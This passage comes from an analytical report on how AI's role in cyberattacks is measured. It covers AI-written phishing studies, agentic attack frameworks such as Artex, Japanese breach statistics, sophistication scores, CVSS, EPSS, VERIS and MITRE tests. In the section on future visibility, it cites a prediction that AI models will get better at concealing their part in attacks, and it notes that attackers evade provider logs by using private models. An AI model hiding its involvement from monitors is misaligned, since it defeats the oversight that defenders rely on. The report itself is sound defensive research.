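False positives, like mistaken survey answers, distort estimates most when AI use is rare. Correcting for a 10% false positive rate would lower the spam estimate by about a tenth but the business email estimate by more than two thirds.

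The study's solution also becomes less reliable over time. It measures false positives on emails from 2022, but people's writing may have changed since then, partly because they now read a lot of AI text. The test for missed AI emails depends on how closely the researchers' own AI emails resemble those of criminals. Many real emails are neither purely human-written nor purely AI-written, since the researchers found signs that attackers use AI to polish their drafts.

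The study counts individual emails, and attackers appear to use AI to produce many reworded versions of one message, so a few prolific senders could account for much of the 51%. The sample includes only emails that Barracuda detected, so if AI-written emails get past its filters more often than others, the study underestimates their share.

Even with these limits, the study is far better evidence than the claim, relayed by ENISA for roughly the same period, that AI supported more than 80% of social engineering. The study found that AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than those written by people, but were no more urgent in tone, which suggests that attackers used AI to improve their English rather than to change their tactics. It covers only the text of emails, so it can't show whether the same attackers used AI to choose victims or write malware.

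### Britain's "marked rise"

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had told the NCSC of incidents involving agentic frameworks. Faisal (2026) adds in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that the attackers made automated attempts on many internet-facing services in quick succession. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold in the network.

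Martin's article doesn't give the number of incidents, their share of all attacks or their rate of growth. The NCSC's annual review doesn't help, because it ends just before the rise began. It covers the twelve months to 31 August 2026, according to the agency's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). Outsiders might be unable to check a figure even if one were published, because the NCSC's threat assessments combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources, according to its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*.

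The frameworks were relatively easy to recognise. The NCSC named six and called Artex the most prominent. It described their activity as noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future frameworks might be harder to detect. Several such tools have been publicly available, so defenders can study what their activity looks like.

The FBI obtained more direct evidence by analysing copies of Artex that attackers controlled. Decipher quotes the FBI's finding that Chinese models were the most prevalent, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The copies the FBI examined may not be typical, but they show that American providers' logs would miss some AI use. An attacker can download a DeepSeek model and run it privately, leaving no provider with a log, or pay for access to it, in which case the log may be in China.

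Better recognition could explain part of the British rise. An investigator who has read about Artex will look for it, and will find AI in a case that might have been recorded as an ordinary break-in a year earlier. But AI attacks probably did increase, since the FBI and Microsoft were independently reporting attacks with such frameworks, and attackers reportedly used Artex against the European Commission in October. The public accounts don't show how large the increase was.

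### Japan's breach reports

Japan has breach figures that Britain lacks, but little evidence about the role of AI. Companies there must report breaches of personal information to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the commission's preliminary figures of 2,094 incidents from 1 April to 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. Of the 2,094 incidents, 830 were in the first 16 days of October. September had 303, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so the daily rate rose about fivefold.

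*Double Trouble* describes many of the breaches as "thought to be engineered with the help of artificial intelligence tools". It doesn't identify who thinks so or give a number for "many". As both articles present them, the commission's figures count unauthorised access regardless of the tools used, and Xinhua's article doesn't mention AI.

One way to estimate AI's part would be to compare the number of reports with the number expected, as epidemiologists do to estimate excess deaths in a pandemic. At September's rate, Japan would have had about 160 reports in those 16 days, so there were roughly 670 more than expected. But attributing the excess to AI would require ruling out other causes, and the way companies report breaches is a strong candidate.

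An attack on a cloud service may leave many of its corporate customers with a breach to report. On 13 November, an attack on Plaid's KARTE service led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, the attack would have produced more reports than the commission received from the previous April to mid-October.

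Jiji Press describes a private survey by MM Research Institute that evidently uses a different unit. The survey found 237 breaches in the whole of November, too few for it to have counted each of KARTE's affected customers separately. Providers of outsourced services accounted for 52 of the breaches, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. These figures suggest that attackers really were turning to shared services, which could make the number of reports grow much faster than the number of attacks.

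The total number of people affected has the same problem. The commission's figure of 260 million is about twice Japan's population because it counts people again each time a breach exposes their data. Xinhua notes that the figures also exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the full scale could be even larger.

AI may well have caused much of the Japanese increase. The timing fits the British reports, and agentic frameworks are good at searching quickly for weaknesses, which could produce a sudden wave of breaches. But this is an inference from timing and plausibility. To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, investigators would have to examine a sample of the breaches for traces of AI and count each attack once, however many companies it affected.

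### Will the evidence get worse?

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that defenders will lose much of their view of how attackers, especially the most skilled ones, use AI. Attackers have reason to leave commercial providers if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if providers' safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. The essay also predicts that attackers will move their conversations to private channels and that AI models will get better at concealing their part in an attack.

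Later events support the point about providers. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the autumn attacks largely to the availability of the frameworks and of "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Resellers also make logs less useful, because the provider sees the reseller's account instead of the attacker's. A fall in malicious accounts at a large AI company could therefore mean that attackers had gone elsewhere.

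AI text may also get harder to detect. Sublime Security quotes a warning that reliable detection may become impossible as models write more like people. By the formula above, if a detector caught 15% of AI emails and wrongly flagged 10% of human ones, an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged emails would change the estimate of prevalence by 20 points. If it flagged both at the same rate, its results would contain no information about prevalence.

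However, the autumn attacks were not hard to detect. Many of the attackers used well-known tools that generated a lot of visible activity, and investigators identified the tools without help from an AI company. The essay predicts that defenders will collect more data as AI-enabled attacks become more common, and suggests that AI agents could help them review large volumes of logs. Honeypots would also keep working if attackers left commercial AI providers, as long as AI agents could still be told apart from other visitors.

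The prediction is the author's judgement, and nobody appears to have measured how the share of AI use that investigators detect has changed over time. It is most convincing for skilled groups, which already avoid public forums and can afford their own tools. In mass attacks that use public frameworks, AI use may even have become easier to detect in 2026. If both trends continue, crude, noisy attacks will make up a growing share of published counts, and readers may conclude that mainly unskilled attackers use AI, because those are the ones who get caught using it.

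## What makes an attack sophisticated, and can it be scored?

To find out whether the attackers who use AI are mostly unskilled, someone has to judge their skill, usually from the attack alone. Reports of attacks are a poor guide because they call so many attacks "sophisticated", and their writers use the word in different ways. It can mean that the technique was new, the attacker was skilled, the attack was carefully planned, it took a lot of money or staff, its messages were convincing, or it simply worked.

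One attack can rank high on some of these and low on others. Suppose the criminal who wants the accounting firm's records emails the bookkeeper about a real invoice from a real supplier, and attaches a ten-year-old spying program that anyone can download. The bookkeeper opens the attachment, and the criminal copies every client's file. The email was convincing and the attack succeeded, but it involved nothing new and cost almost nothing. Now suppose an intelligence agency spends a year preparing to enter the same firm through a software flaw that nobody else knows about, but the firm happens to switch to other software the day before the attack. The agency's attack was novel, skilled, well planned and expensive, but it achieved nothing. Which attack is more sophisticated depends on which meaning of the word is used.

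### Why victims and vendors favour the word

Ben Buchanan's 2017 Belfer Center essay, *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, compares two cases from 2015. In the first, the security company Kaspersky exposed a group it called Equation, which was probably a division of the US National Security Agency. Equation had put malicious code into the firmware of hard drives, the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system, so wiping the drive did not remove the code. In the second, the British telecoms company TalkTalk described a breach of its mobile sales site as "sophisticated and coordinated". In at least one of TalkTalk's breaches that year, the intruders reportedly used SQL injection, an old technique that basic security measures block. Police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old.

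Victims have reasons to exaggerate how sophisticated an attack was. Disclosure laws force companies to admit that they have lost customers' data, and a company looks less negligent if no reasonable precaution would have kept the intruder out. An insurance claim is also more credible if the event was beyond the policyholder's control, although Buchanan expected this effect to weaken as the insurance market developed. Saying that the attacker used AI would be an equally good excuse today.

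The security companies that investigate breaches compete for attention. In 2013 one of them, Mandiant, drew major press coverage with a report on a Chinese military hacking unit. Other companies followed with their own, and critics nicknamed the genre "Advanced Persistent Marketing". In a shorter article for The Cipher Brief, Buchanan adds that some exaggeration may come from ignorance, because outside observers, especially journalists, lack the forensic data to examine a case carefully.

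Buchanan wants analysts to judge how attackers worked instead of whether they succeeded. He borrows six technical components from David Aitel, a former NSA operator: where the attackers get their tools, how they use them, how they communicate over the network, how much they test, whether their access survives attempts to remove it, and how well they keep the discovery of one operation from exposing others. Buchanan adds speed, mistakes and the ambition of the mission. Equation ranks near the top for surviving removal, and TalkTalk's intruders rank near the bottom on almost everything. But he assigns no points or weights, so two analysts using the framework could disagree about whether a fast, careless attack was more sophisticated than a slow, careful one.

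Even a perfect assessment of an attack may reveal little about the attacker. Skilled groups have an incentive to use the simplest tool that works, which Buchanan calls the conservation of sophistication. Public tools save money, give investigators fewer clues and keep rare capabilities secret. Researchers believe that the Equation group, for example, used its hard-drive technique only five times.

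### The Targeted Threat Index

The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, devised a numerical score for emails that carry malware to human rights organisations. Hardy (2013), in *Targeted Threat Index*, set out the first version. Hardy, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, in a longer paper also called *Targeted Threat Index*, refined it the following year. The index multiplies a rating of the message by a rating of the malware:

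score = targeting (0 to 5) × technical level (1 to 2)

| Targeting | The email |
|---|---|
| 0 | Is not aimed at this recipient, like most spam |
| 1 | Is aimed at the recipient, but has irrelevant or obviously false content |
| 2 | Is relevant, but looks questionable, for example because of poor spelling |
| 3 | Is relevant, looks legitimate and names a real person or organisation as its sender |
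| 4 | Is also personalised for the recipient or the recipient's organisation |
| 5 | Also refers to confidential information, such as the minutes of an internal meeting |

The technical level depends on how well the malware hides and resists analysis. Malware scores 1 with no protection, 1.25 with one simple method and 1.5 with several. Adding an advanced method raises the score to 1.75. To score 2, the malware must have several advanced methods and be "clearly designed by a professional software engineering team".

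Hardy's example is a set of four emails to Tibetan organisations. All four carried variants of Gh0st RAT, a well-known spying program, and scored 1.25 for technical level. One email reused what appeared to be a stolen conversation about a group's visit to Dharamsala, and its attachment contained the real itinerary. It scored 5 for targeting and 6.25 in total. Another was vague, and its attachment wouldn't open unless the recipient renamed the file. It scored 1 for targeting, so the formula gives a total of 1.25, though Hardy prints it as 1.

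Hardy and colleagues also scored an email that carried FinFisher, an advanced commercial spying product, to activists from Bahrain. The malware earned the maximum of 2, but the message was poorly customised and also got a 2, so the attack scored 4 when the two were multiplied. The old, simple program sent with the stolen itinerary therefore outranks FinFisher. Even the best-hidden malware can only double the email's score, so a level-2 email can never exceed 4, while a level-5 email gets at least 5 with the crudest malware. Hardy and colleagues defend this by arguing that malware sent by email infects nobody unless the recipient opens it.

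In practice, the index ranked emails mostly by how persuasive their messages were, because nearly all the malware was simple. Of the 750 emails in the 2013 data, 599 scored above zero, and their average technical level was 1.24.

Reliability depends on whether different raters would give the same email the same score. Five people rated the messages independently, using a book of rules and examples. The team regularly checked their agreement and discussed doubtful cases, and two authors then reviewed the ratings. Most statistics on cyberattacks are produced with less care. But the description of the procedure doesn't include a figure for how often the raters agreed, and raters could reasonably disagree about some of the emails. One of the four Tibetan emails was vague and named no recipient, which suggests a low rating, but it also appeared to come from an activist's hacked account, which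 the 2013 scale mentions under level 4. Hardy gave it a 3. A rater who chose 2 would have lowered the total from 3.75 to 2.5.

Raters also need background knowledge about the recipient's context. Only someone familiar with Tibetan politics would notice that an email's password was the Dalai Lama's birthday, or know whether a meeting was public. Hardy and colleagues thought this need ruled out automatic scoring and was probably why no standard system existed.

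The index does not adjust for the age of a flaw, and its technical level does not account for how the malware gets in. If an AI model discovered a new flaw and an attacker used it to deliver ordinary malware, the score would be the same as for a known flaw. Hardy and colleagues suggest that a future version could add points for a previously unknown flaw, or subtract them when attackers use a public tool that defenders easily detect.

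A larger obstacle to using the index for AI-enabled attacks in general is that Hardy and colleagues designed it for political spying. Financially motivated malware gets 0 for targeting, however advanced it is, and the formula multiplies by that score, so the total is also 0. Most ransomware would therefore get the same score as spam.

### Scoring an attack by its hardest step

A newer metric covers whole attacks. *Characterizing Cyber Attacks against Space Infrastructures with Missing Data* (Ear, Castanon Remy and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on satellites, their ground stations, their users and the links between them. It describes each attack as a chain of steps, using the tactics and techniques in MITRE ATT&CK and in SPARTA, a similar catalogue for space systems. Each tactic and technique has a sophistication score from 0 to 1, and a chain's sophistication is given by two numbers,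 the highest score among its tactics and the highest among its techniques.

Public accounts of these attacks leave out most of the steps, with only two on record for the average attack. Ear and colleagues therefore worked out which other steps could have connected the known ones, and often arrived at many possible chains for one attack. If *M*₁, *M*₂, …, *M*ₙ are the highest scores in each of *n* possible chains, then

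upper bound = max(*M*₁, *M*₂, …, *M*ₙ)

lower bound = min(*M*₁, *M*₂, …, *M*ₙ)

Ear and colleagues define these bounds separately for tactics and techniques. Suppose the evidence fits two chains. In one, the hardest tactic is Initial Access, which they score at 0.5. In the other, the intruder also had to get past the defences, which adds Defense Evasion, scored at 0.9. The attack's tactic score then lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The lower bound is the minimum capability the attacker must have had.

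The case study covers 108 attacks and 6,206 possible chains, but it reports only the upper bounds. For 60 of the attacks, both upper bounds were 0.5 or less, where 0.5 is the score for average sophistication. This result is fairly robust to the missing data, because if the most demanding chain that fits the evidence is no more sophisticated than average, the real one wasn't either, provided that it is among the possible chains listed.

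Ear and colleagues also conclude that attacks on space systems are becoming more sophisticated, but upper bounds are weak evidence for that. Adding a possible chain can raise the upper bound but never lower it, so an attack may look more sophisticated because its records are worse. The German-American satellite RoSat was permanently damaged in 1998 when it turned its sensor towards the sun. It accounts for 432 of the chains and has a tactic score of 0.9, one of the highest in the study. Someone had broken into the NASA centre that controlled it, but a scientist from the RoSat project denies that the break-in caused the damage, so it may have been a malfunction.

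The metric depends even more on expert judgement than the Targeted Threat Index does. Ear and colleagues scored 14 tactics and 107 techniques from their own expertise. They call these measurements subjective and suggest that better ones may take a community effort. They don't report having other experts repeat the scoring. Changing the score of a single tactic can greatly change the results. About 70% of the 41 jamming attacks have a tactic score of 0.5, and the rest have 0.9 because they involved Defense Evasion. If another expert gave that tactic 0.6, the gap between the two groups would shrink from 0.4 to 0.1.

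Using the maximum step score also leaves out planning. An attack with one difficult step gets the same score as an attack with ten equally difficult steps, and an operation that patiently combines a dozen ordinary steps scores no higher than the hardest of them. An AI agent that carried out those dozen steps in minutes would get the same score.

The scores also stay fixed over time. A technique has the same value in an attack from 1998 as in one from 2019, although methods that once required an expert often end up in free tools. But updating the scores can reverse the trend they show. Suppose that one attack in ten uses a technique with a score of 0.9, and all the others score 0.5, so the average is 0.54. AI then makes the technique easy, and half of all attacks use it. With the old scores, the average rises to 0.70. If the experts lower the technique's score to 0.5, the average falls to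 0.50. Sophistication has risen if it means what attacks can do, but fallen if it means how hard they are to carry out.

### What AI changes

Before AI, a simple attack could come from anyone, including a capable agency saving its best tools, but a complex one had to come from somebody with the skill to build it or the money to buy it. Even then, Guitton and Korzak (2013) argued in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution* that an attack's sophistication may not be enough to determine its origin. FinFisher's users, for example, had bought it, so its quality was evidence of their budget rather than their programming skill.

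VoidLink, the malware whose developer Check Point Research monitored, is the clearest example of how AI weakens the inference further. Its structure initially suggested that a well-resourced organisation had built it. But the malware was growing much faster than the schedule in its planning documents implied. The researchers found that an AI model had written the plan, and that one person had probably taken VoidLink from an idea to working malware in less than a week.

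According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), the developer's own security lapse revealed the use of AI. An analyst who had only the finished program might still think a well-funded team built it. That is a problem for any score that includes a guess about the attacker, as the top technical level of the Targeted Threat Index does. A rater who looked only at VoidLink's code could have given it a 2, for professional engineering by a team, even though there was no such team.

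However, VoidLink is better evidence that complex malware can be built without a large staff or much time than that it can be built without skill. Techzine describes its developer as technically skilled, so the case doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same. Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026) adds that Check Point found the malware early in development and that nobody had used it in an attack, so we don't know how well it would have worked against a real target.

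In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) makes the broader claim that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. It describes a hacktivist with stolen access keys, several people seeking money and a state spy, each of whom kept up a campaign against multiple victims. The company writes that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. In its study of 832 banned accounts, it similarly challenges the use of technical sophistication to judge how much risk an attacker poses. The company can see from its logs what these users asked for, but it can only estimate what they could have done without AI.

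Others disagree about how far the change has gone. Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote the National Academies' report, told ASU News in *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* that launching a sophisticated attack used to require a fairly sophisticated attacker, and "now that is no longer true". The National Academies forecast only that such attacks will need less expertise, so skill may still matter. This fits the evidence better, since VoidLink's developer knew a lot about programming, and someone has to recognise when an AI's work is good enough to use.

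Some of the older signs of skill have become less informative too. Buchanan treated speed as a mark of experienced attackers, but in the break-in that Microsoft analysed, software was running several tasks at once within minutes. On the Targeted Threat Index, poor spelling limits an email to level 2, and a chatbot can easily correct it. A single request may now turn up personal details that used to take an evening of research. Level 5 is harder to reach this way, because a model can't invent a firm's confidential meeting minutes, which somebody has to steal first.

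An attack and its attacker therefore need separate scores. If the average attack became more complex next year, skilled groups might have become more active, or novices might have acquired better tools, and a single sophistication score wouldn't show which had happened. Governments might watch a few known groups more closely in the first case, and look at who has access to which models in the second.

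### Sophistication or effects?

Some of these difficulties would disappear if analysts recorded only what attacks did, such as how many records the attackers took or how long a hospital was without its computers. Victims care about the damage, and a simple attack can cause a great deal. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness before Canada's parliament described the attack that took down systems at the shipping company Maersk as "repackaged code that was effectively employed". That attack would have scored near the bottom for novelty. Counting effects would also give victims and vendors less opportunity to exaggerate an attack with words like "sophisticated".

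But counting effects also requires judgement. Ear and colleagues scored the consequences of the 108 attacks they studied from 0 to 1, again relying on their own expertise. Effects depend heavily on the victim, too. TalkTalk's intruders did serious harm because the company had neglected basic precautions, and the same attack on a better-defended company might have done none. A rise in damage could therefore mean that attackers had improved or that defenders had become careless. VoidLink, which had harmed nobody when researchers found it, wouldn't appear in a count of effects.

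The best reason to keep measuring sophistication is that it helps show which defences would have been enough. In 48 of the 108 space attacks, the attackers used techniques that scored 0.4 or less to place themselves on the path of a signal. Ear and colleagues conclude that properly securing the links to users, for example with encryption, could have stopped nearly half of the attacks, although old satellites with weak computers make that difficult. Buchanan similarly argues that basic security would stop many of the less capable attackers and let defenders concentrate on the few dangerous ones. If AI is giving complex methods to ordinary criminals, the share of attacks that basic measures can stop should fall. A record of attackers' methods could reveal this decline even while the damage was still small.

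This supports recording how complex an attack was much more than it supports ranking the people behind it. It also favours specific observations over a total score. Investigators can usually establish whether an email quoted a confidential document, even if they may never agree on whether it deserves a 3 or a 4. Hardy and colleagues allow analysts to use the targeting rating without the technical one. The FinFisher email combined excellent malware with a clumsy message, which is more useful to know than that the attack scored 4 out of 10.

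## What do security's existing shared measures show?

Security specialists already share measures for scoring software flaws, recording breaches in a common vocabulary, testing products against imitated attacks and ranking incidents by harm. Nobody designed these measures to show AI's role in an attack, but their designers had to deal with incomplete evidence and with people who had reasons to prefer a particular answer. Designers of a metric for AI-enabled attacks would face the same problems.

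### CVSS and the people who score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or more are Critical. FIRST, a non-profit that supports incident response teams, maintains the system. Many companies use its scores to decide which flaws to fix first.

In version 3.1, a scorer chooses values for eight inputs. Four describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker has to be, whether the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether somebody else has to act, for example by opening a file. Three describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, Scope, records whether the harm can spread beyond the component that contains the flaw.

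Each choice has a number, and a formula turns the numbers into a score. According to the security company Sophos, the formula combines an impact score with an exploitability score. One example in FIRST's documentation is CVE-2009-0658, a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that an attacker exploits by getting someone to open a malformed PDF. All three kinds of harm are rated High, which is worth 0.56 each. The attack is local (0.55) and needs no special conditions (0.77) or prior access (0.85), but a user has to act (0.62).

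impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 1.83

The sum is 7.71, which CVSS rounds up to 7.8.

CVSS gives the same score to everyone who chooses the same inputs, but people often choose different inputs. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each. Of those who scored the Acrobat flaw, about 40% rated the attack as coming over the network, in some cases because the PDF would arrive that way. About 40% rated the scope as changed. Even if users agreed on every other input, these two choices would allow four different scores for the same flaw.

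| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Local attack | 7.8 (High) | 8.6 (High) |
| Network attack | 8.8 (High) | 9.6 (Critical) |

FIRST's guidance supports a score of 7.8, but it is spread over several documents that about 30% of the participants had never read. People who consulted the documents while scoring were more accurate, but years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. The Scope metric caused the most trouble, and one participant compared people's opinions on it to coin tosses.

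The same person can also rate a flaw differently at different times. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed their severity rating for at least one. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) changed.

Wunder and colleagues chose inputs and flaws that experienced users had called troublesome, so people probably agree more about a typical flaw. But these were common types of flaw, and an earlier study by Holm and Afridi also found a lot of disagreement using flaws picked mostly at random. In that study, 38% of the ratings differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

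Some participants started from the score they wanted. One thought a minor weakness deserved a Low rating and got it by "arbitrarily selecting" an attack that requires physical access. A rater who already believes that an AI-enabled attack was sophisticated could likewise adjust a metric's inputs until the score matches that belief.

### Severity used as risk

FIRST stresses that CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. A severe flaw poses little risk if no attacker is interested in it, or if the only computer with the flaw is isolated from all others. Yet 56% of the participants used CVSS to assess risk, and 59% used it to set priorities.

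CVSS has optional scores that adjust for such circumstances, but only 55% of the participants used them at work. The NVD, the best-known public source of scores, provides only the base score. A national database can't know how each company has set up its computers, so the score that is easiest to find leaves out much of what a company needs to know.

The weights are also hard to defend. Spring and colleagues, cited by Wunder and colleagues, found no empirical or theoretical justification for the formula. No observation could show that the multiplier for impact should be 6.42 rather than 5 or 8. The weights in the Targeted Threat Index also rest on its designers' judgement.

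Version 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, addresses several of these complaints. It replaces Scope with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. Scorers can also now rate user interaction as "passive" or "active" (Rapid7, 2023). That may settle a disagreement among participants in Wunder and colleagues' study over whether merely visiting a web page counted as interaction.

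The new version also labels each score with the inputs behind it. CVSS-B uses only the base inputs, and CVSS-BTE adds information about threats and the user's environment. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that the calculation assumes the worst case when the extra information is missing. A reader who sees "CVSS-B" therefore knows that the score might fall once someone checks whether attackers are using the flaw. Published figures on AI-enabled attacks rarely have such a label.

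### EPSS and the value of being wrong

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a particular flaw in the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model trained on past attacks to identify characteristics that make exploitation more likely, such as publicly available attack code. FIRST publishes new estimates daily.

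Events can prove such estimates wrong, which is their great advantage. If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a probability of 10% each, attackers should try to exploit about 100 of them in the following month. If they try 300, the estimates were too low. The Acrobat flaw's score of 7.8 can't be tested this way, because nothing that happens in a month could show that it should have been 7.2.

FIRST compared how well the two systems help defenders choose which flaws to fix, using about 139,000 published flaws and the attacks recorded over 30 days in October 2023. Attackers targeted fewer than 3% of the flaws in that period.

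| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws that the rule catches | Share of fixes spent on attacked flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| Fix everything with an EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3% | 63% | 65% |

The EPSS rule misses more of the attacked flaws than the CVSS rule but takes about a twentieth of the work. The comparison is a little unfair because CVSS was never meant to predict attacks, but it shows how much extra work comes from treating severity as risk.

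EPSS gets its attack data from the sensors of companies that share data with FIRST, so it treats an attack that no sensor detects as if it hadn't happened. It also doesn't predict how much damage an attack would do. And because it is trained on past attacks, it could underestimate exploitation if AI suddenly made attack tools much easier to write, but that error would become visible within months if the sensors detected the new attacks.

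Establishing AI's role in an attack is harder than establishing that someone tried to exploit a known flaw, so a similar prediction about AI-enabled attacks would be harder to test.

### VERIS, a shared vocabulary for breaches

Verizon can combine its contributors' records in its breach study because it translates them all into one vocabulary, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS), which it created in 2010. Wade Baker, who managed the team behind VERIS, explains in Verizon's *VERIS Framework Enables the Sharing of Security Incident Data Across the Globe* that security had no universal language for describing incidents.

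A VERIS record mainly describes who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and how those assets were affected. Suppose the criminal from earlier tricks the accounting firm's bookkeeper into giving up a password and copies the client records from a server. The actor is external, with a financial motive. The actions are Phishing, by email, and Use of stolen creds. The affected assets are a person and a server, and the harm is a loss of confidentiality. The investigator can also record how long the stages of the incident took, from seconds to years, and a level of confidence from "High" to "None".

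Some contributors use VERIS themselves, and Verizon converts other contributors' records to it. According to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, software checks the records every night for about two months. An incident normally needs at least seven details across 34 possible fields to be included.

A count of AI use would depend heavily on how it handles missing information. Verizon treats "unknown" as "unmeasured" and leaves a breach out of the sample for any question whose answer is unknown. Suppose investigators find AI in 10 of 100 breaches, rule it out in another 10 and can't tell in the remaining 80. Verizon's rule would give 10 of 20, or 50%. Counting the unknown cases as "no" would give 10%. Neither figure is reliable, because investigators can confirm AI use much more easily than they can rule it out.

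Shared definitions also have to change sometimes, and this can create false trends. The 2025 edition of Verizon's report listed network devices, such as routers, among the affected assets in 0.3% of breaches, and the 2026 edition listed them in 5%. Between the two editions, Verizon moved cases involving remote access from the "Server" category to "Network". Under the new rule, the earlier figure would have been 1.5%, so the share rose about threefold, not seventeenfold as the published figures suggest.

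The report's sample may be unrepresentative even though its incidents are described in a common vocabulary. Publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to be included than classified ones, and ransomware may be overrepresented because records of it are so plentiful. The margin of error for breaches, at most 0.9 percentage points, doesn't reflect these biases because it covers only chance variation in sampling. In an appendix, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to confuse the share of breaches that involve ransomware, 48%, with an organisation's chance of suffering a ransomware attack. Estimating that chance would require data on organisations that had no breach.

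### Can VERIS record AI use?

VERIS doesn't appear to have a standard way to record that an attacker used AI. AI isn't among the values for actions in *vcdb-labels.json*, a 2024 list from the public database of VERIS records.

Adding a yes-or-no field would be easy, but AI agents also blur the distinction VERIS makes between malware and hacking. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre that translates between VERIS and ATT&CK, describes the Malware category as automated activity and the Hacking category as "hands-on-keyboard activity". An AI agent that types commands into a victim's server is automated, but it does what a person at a keyboard would do. Two analysts could reasonably put the same attack in different categories, and growing use of agents might then look like a shift from hacking to malware.

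VERIS is better suited to the Medicare breach, in which nobody ordered an attack. It allows "not applicable" as the motive for an unintentional action and has a category for errors, including malfunctions. ATT&CK covers only deliberate behaviour, so the Center doesn't translate errors into it. If analysts classed the Medicare breach as an error, it would be in the VERIS data but missing from any analysis based on the translation.

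VERIS also lacks a way to record the order of actions, which Verizon mentions in its notes for users as a possible addition for version 2.0. A record with an AI field might therefore show that an attacker used both AI and a stolen password, but not whether AI helped to steal the password.

Organisations can adapt VERIS without waiting for Verizon. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* acknowledges "unendorsed changes" made to suit local use. A company could add an AI field in the same way, but it could pool its records with other organisations' only if they all defined the field the same way. The mapping between VERIS and ATT&CK also needs upkeep. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense updated it in 2023 to ATT&CK version 12.1, and by late 2025 MITRE had reached version 18.

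### Tests with known answers

Breach records depend on what investigators notice, but the organisers of a test carry out the attacks themselves, so they know what a security product should have found. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used this approach in 1998 and 1999 to evaluate intrusion detection software for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The laboratory generated artificial traffic to resemble that of an Air Force base and inserted attacks into it, because real traffic would have contained private messages and nobody could have been sure of labelling every attack in it.

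*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), by John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University, criticised the evaluations. McHugh mainly objected that the laboratory hadn't shown that its background traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that matter for false alarms. Real networks carry a lot of malformed but harmless data, which can set off false alarms. If the artificial traffic contained too little of it, products would raise fewer false alarms in the test than in use. McHugh also criticised the mix of attacks, which didn't reflect how often each kind occurred in practice. He objected to counting false alarms per day because a detector with a constant error rate raises twice as many if traffic doubles.

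In 2003 Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan strengthened his case by finding that certain values of a routine counter in the 1999 data appeared only in hostile traffic. A detector could therefore do well by recognising those values, which were an accident of the simulation. Researchers still used the DARPA data and a dataset derived from it for many years, partly because labelled alternatives were scarce and everyone could compare results on the same files.

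MITRE has tested commercial products since 2019 in its ATT&CK Evaluations. Its staff imitate the methods of known groups step by step and record what each product detects, using the technique names from the ATT&CK catalogue. The 2025 round imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese state-backed group Mustang Panda, according to SC Media. MITRE (2025) announced that this round was also the first to include an attack on cloud services. Changing the attacks keeps the test relevant but makes it harder to compare results from different years.

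MITRE doesn't rank the products, so vendors do it themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that Microsoft used its "ranking" for promotion. Palo Alto Networks announced its withdrawal from the next round in a statement that also advertised "100% technique-level detections" in the previous two.

An analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warned that a vendor claiming 100% is probably showing only the flattering parts of its results, using unrealistic settings or treating the evaluation as a competition. Palo Alto Networks said its result involved no configuration changes, but this only partly answers the complaint about settings, because a product can start the test with settings that would annoy any real customer. A product that raised an alarm at everything would also detect 100% of the attack. The 2025 round put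 more emphasis on the quality of alerts, which makes indiscriminate alerting less attractive.

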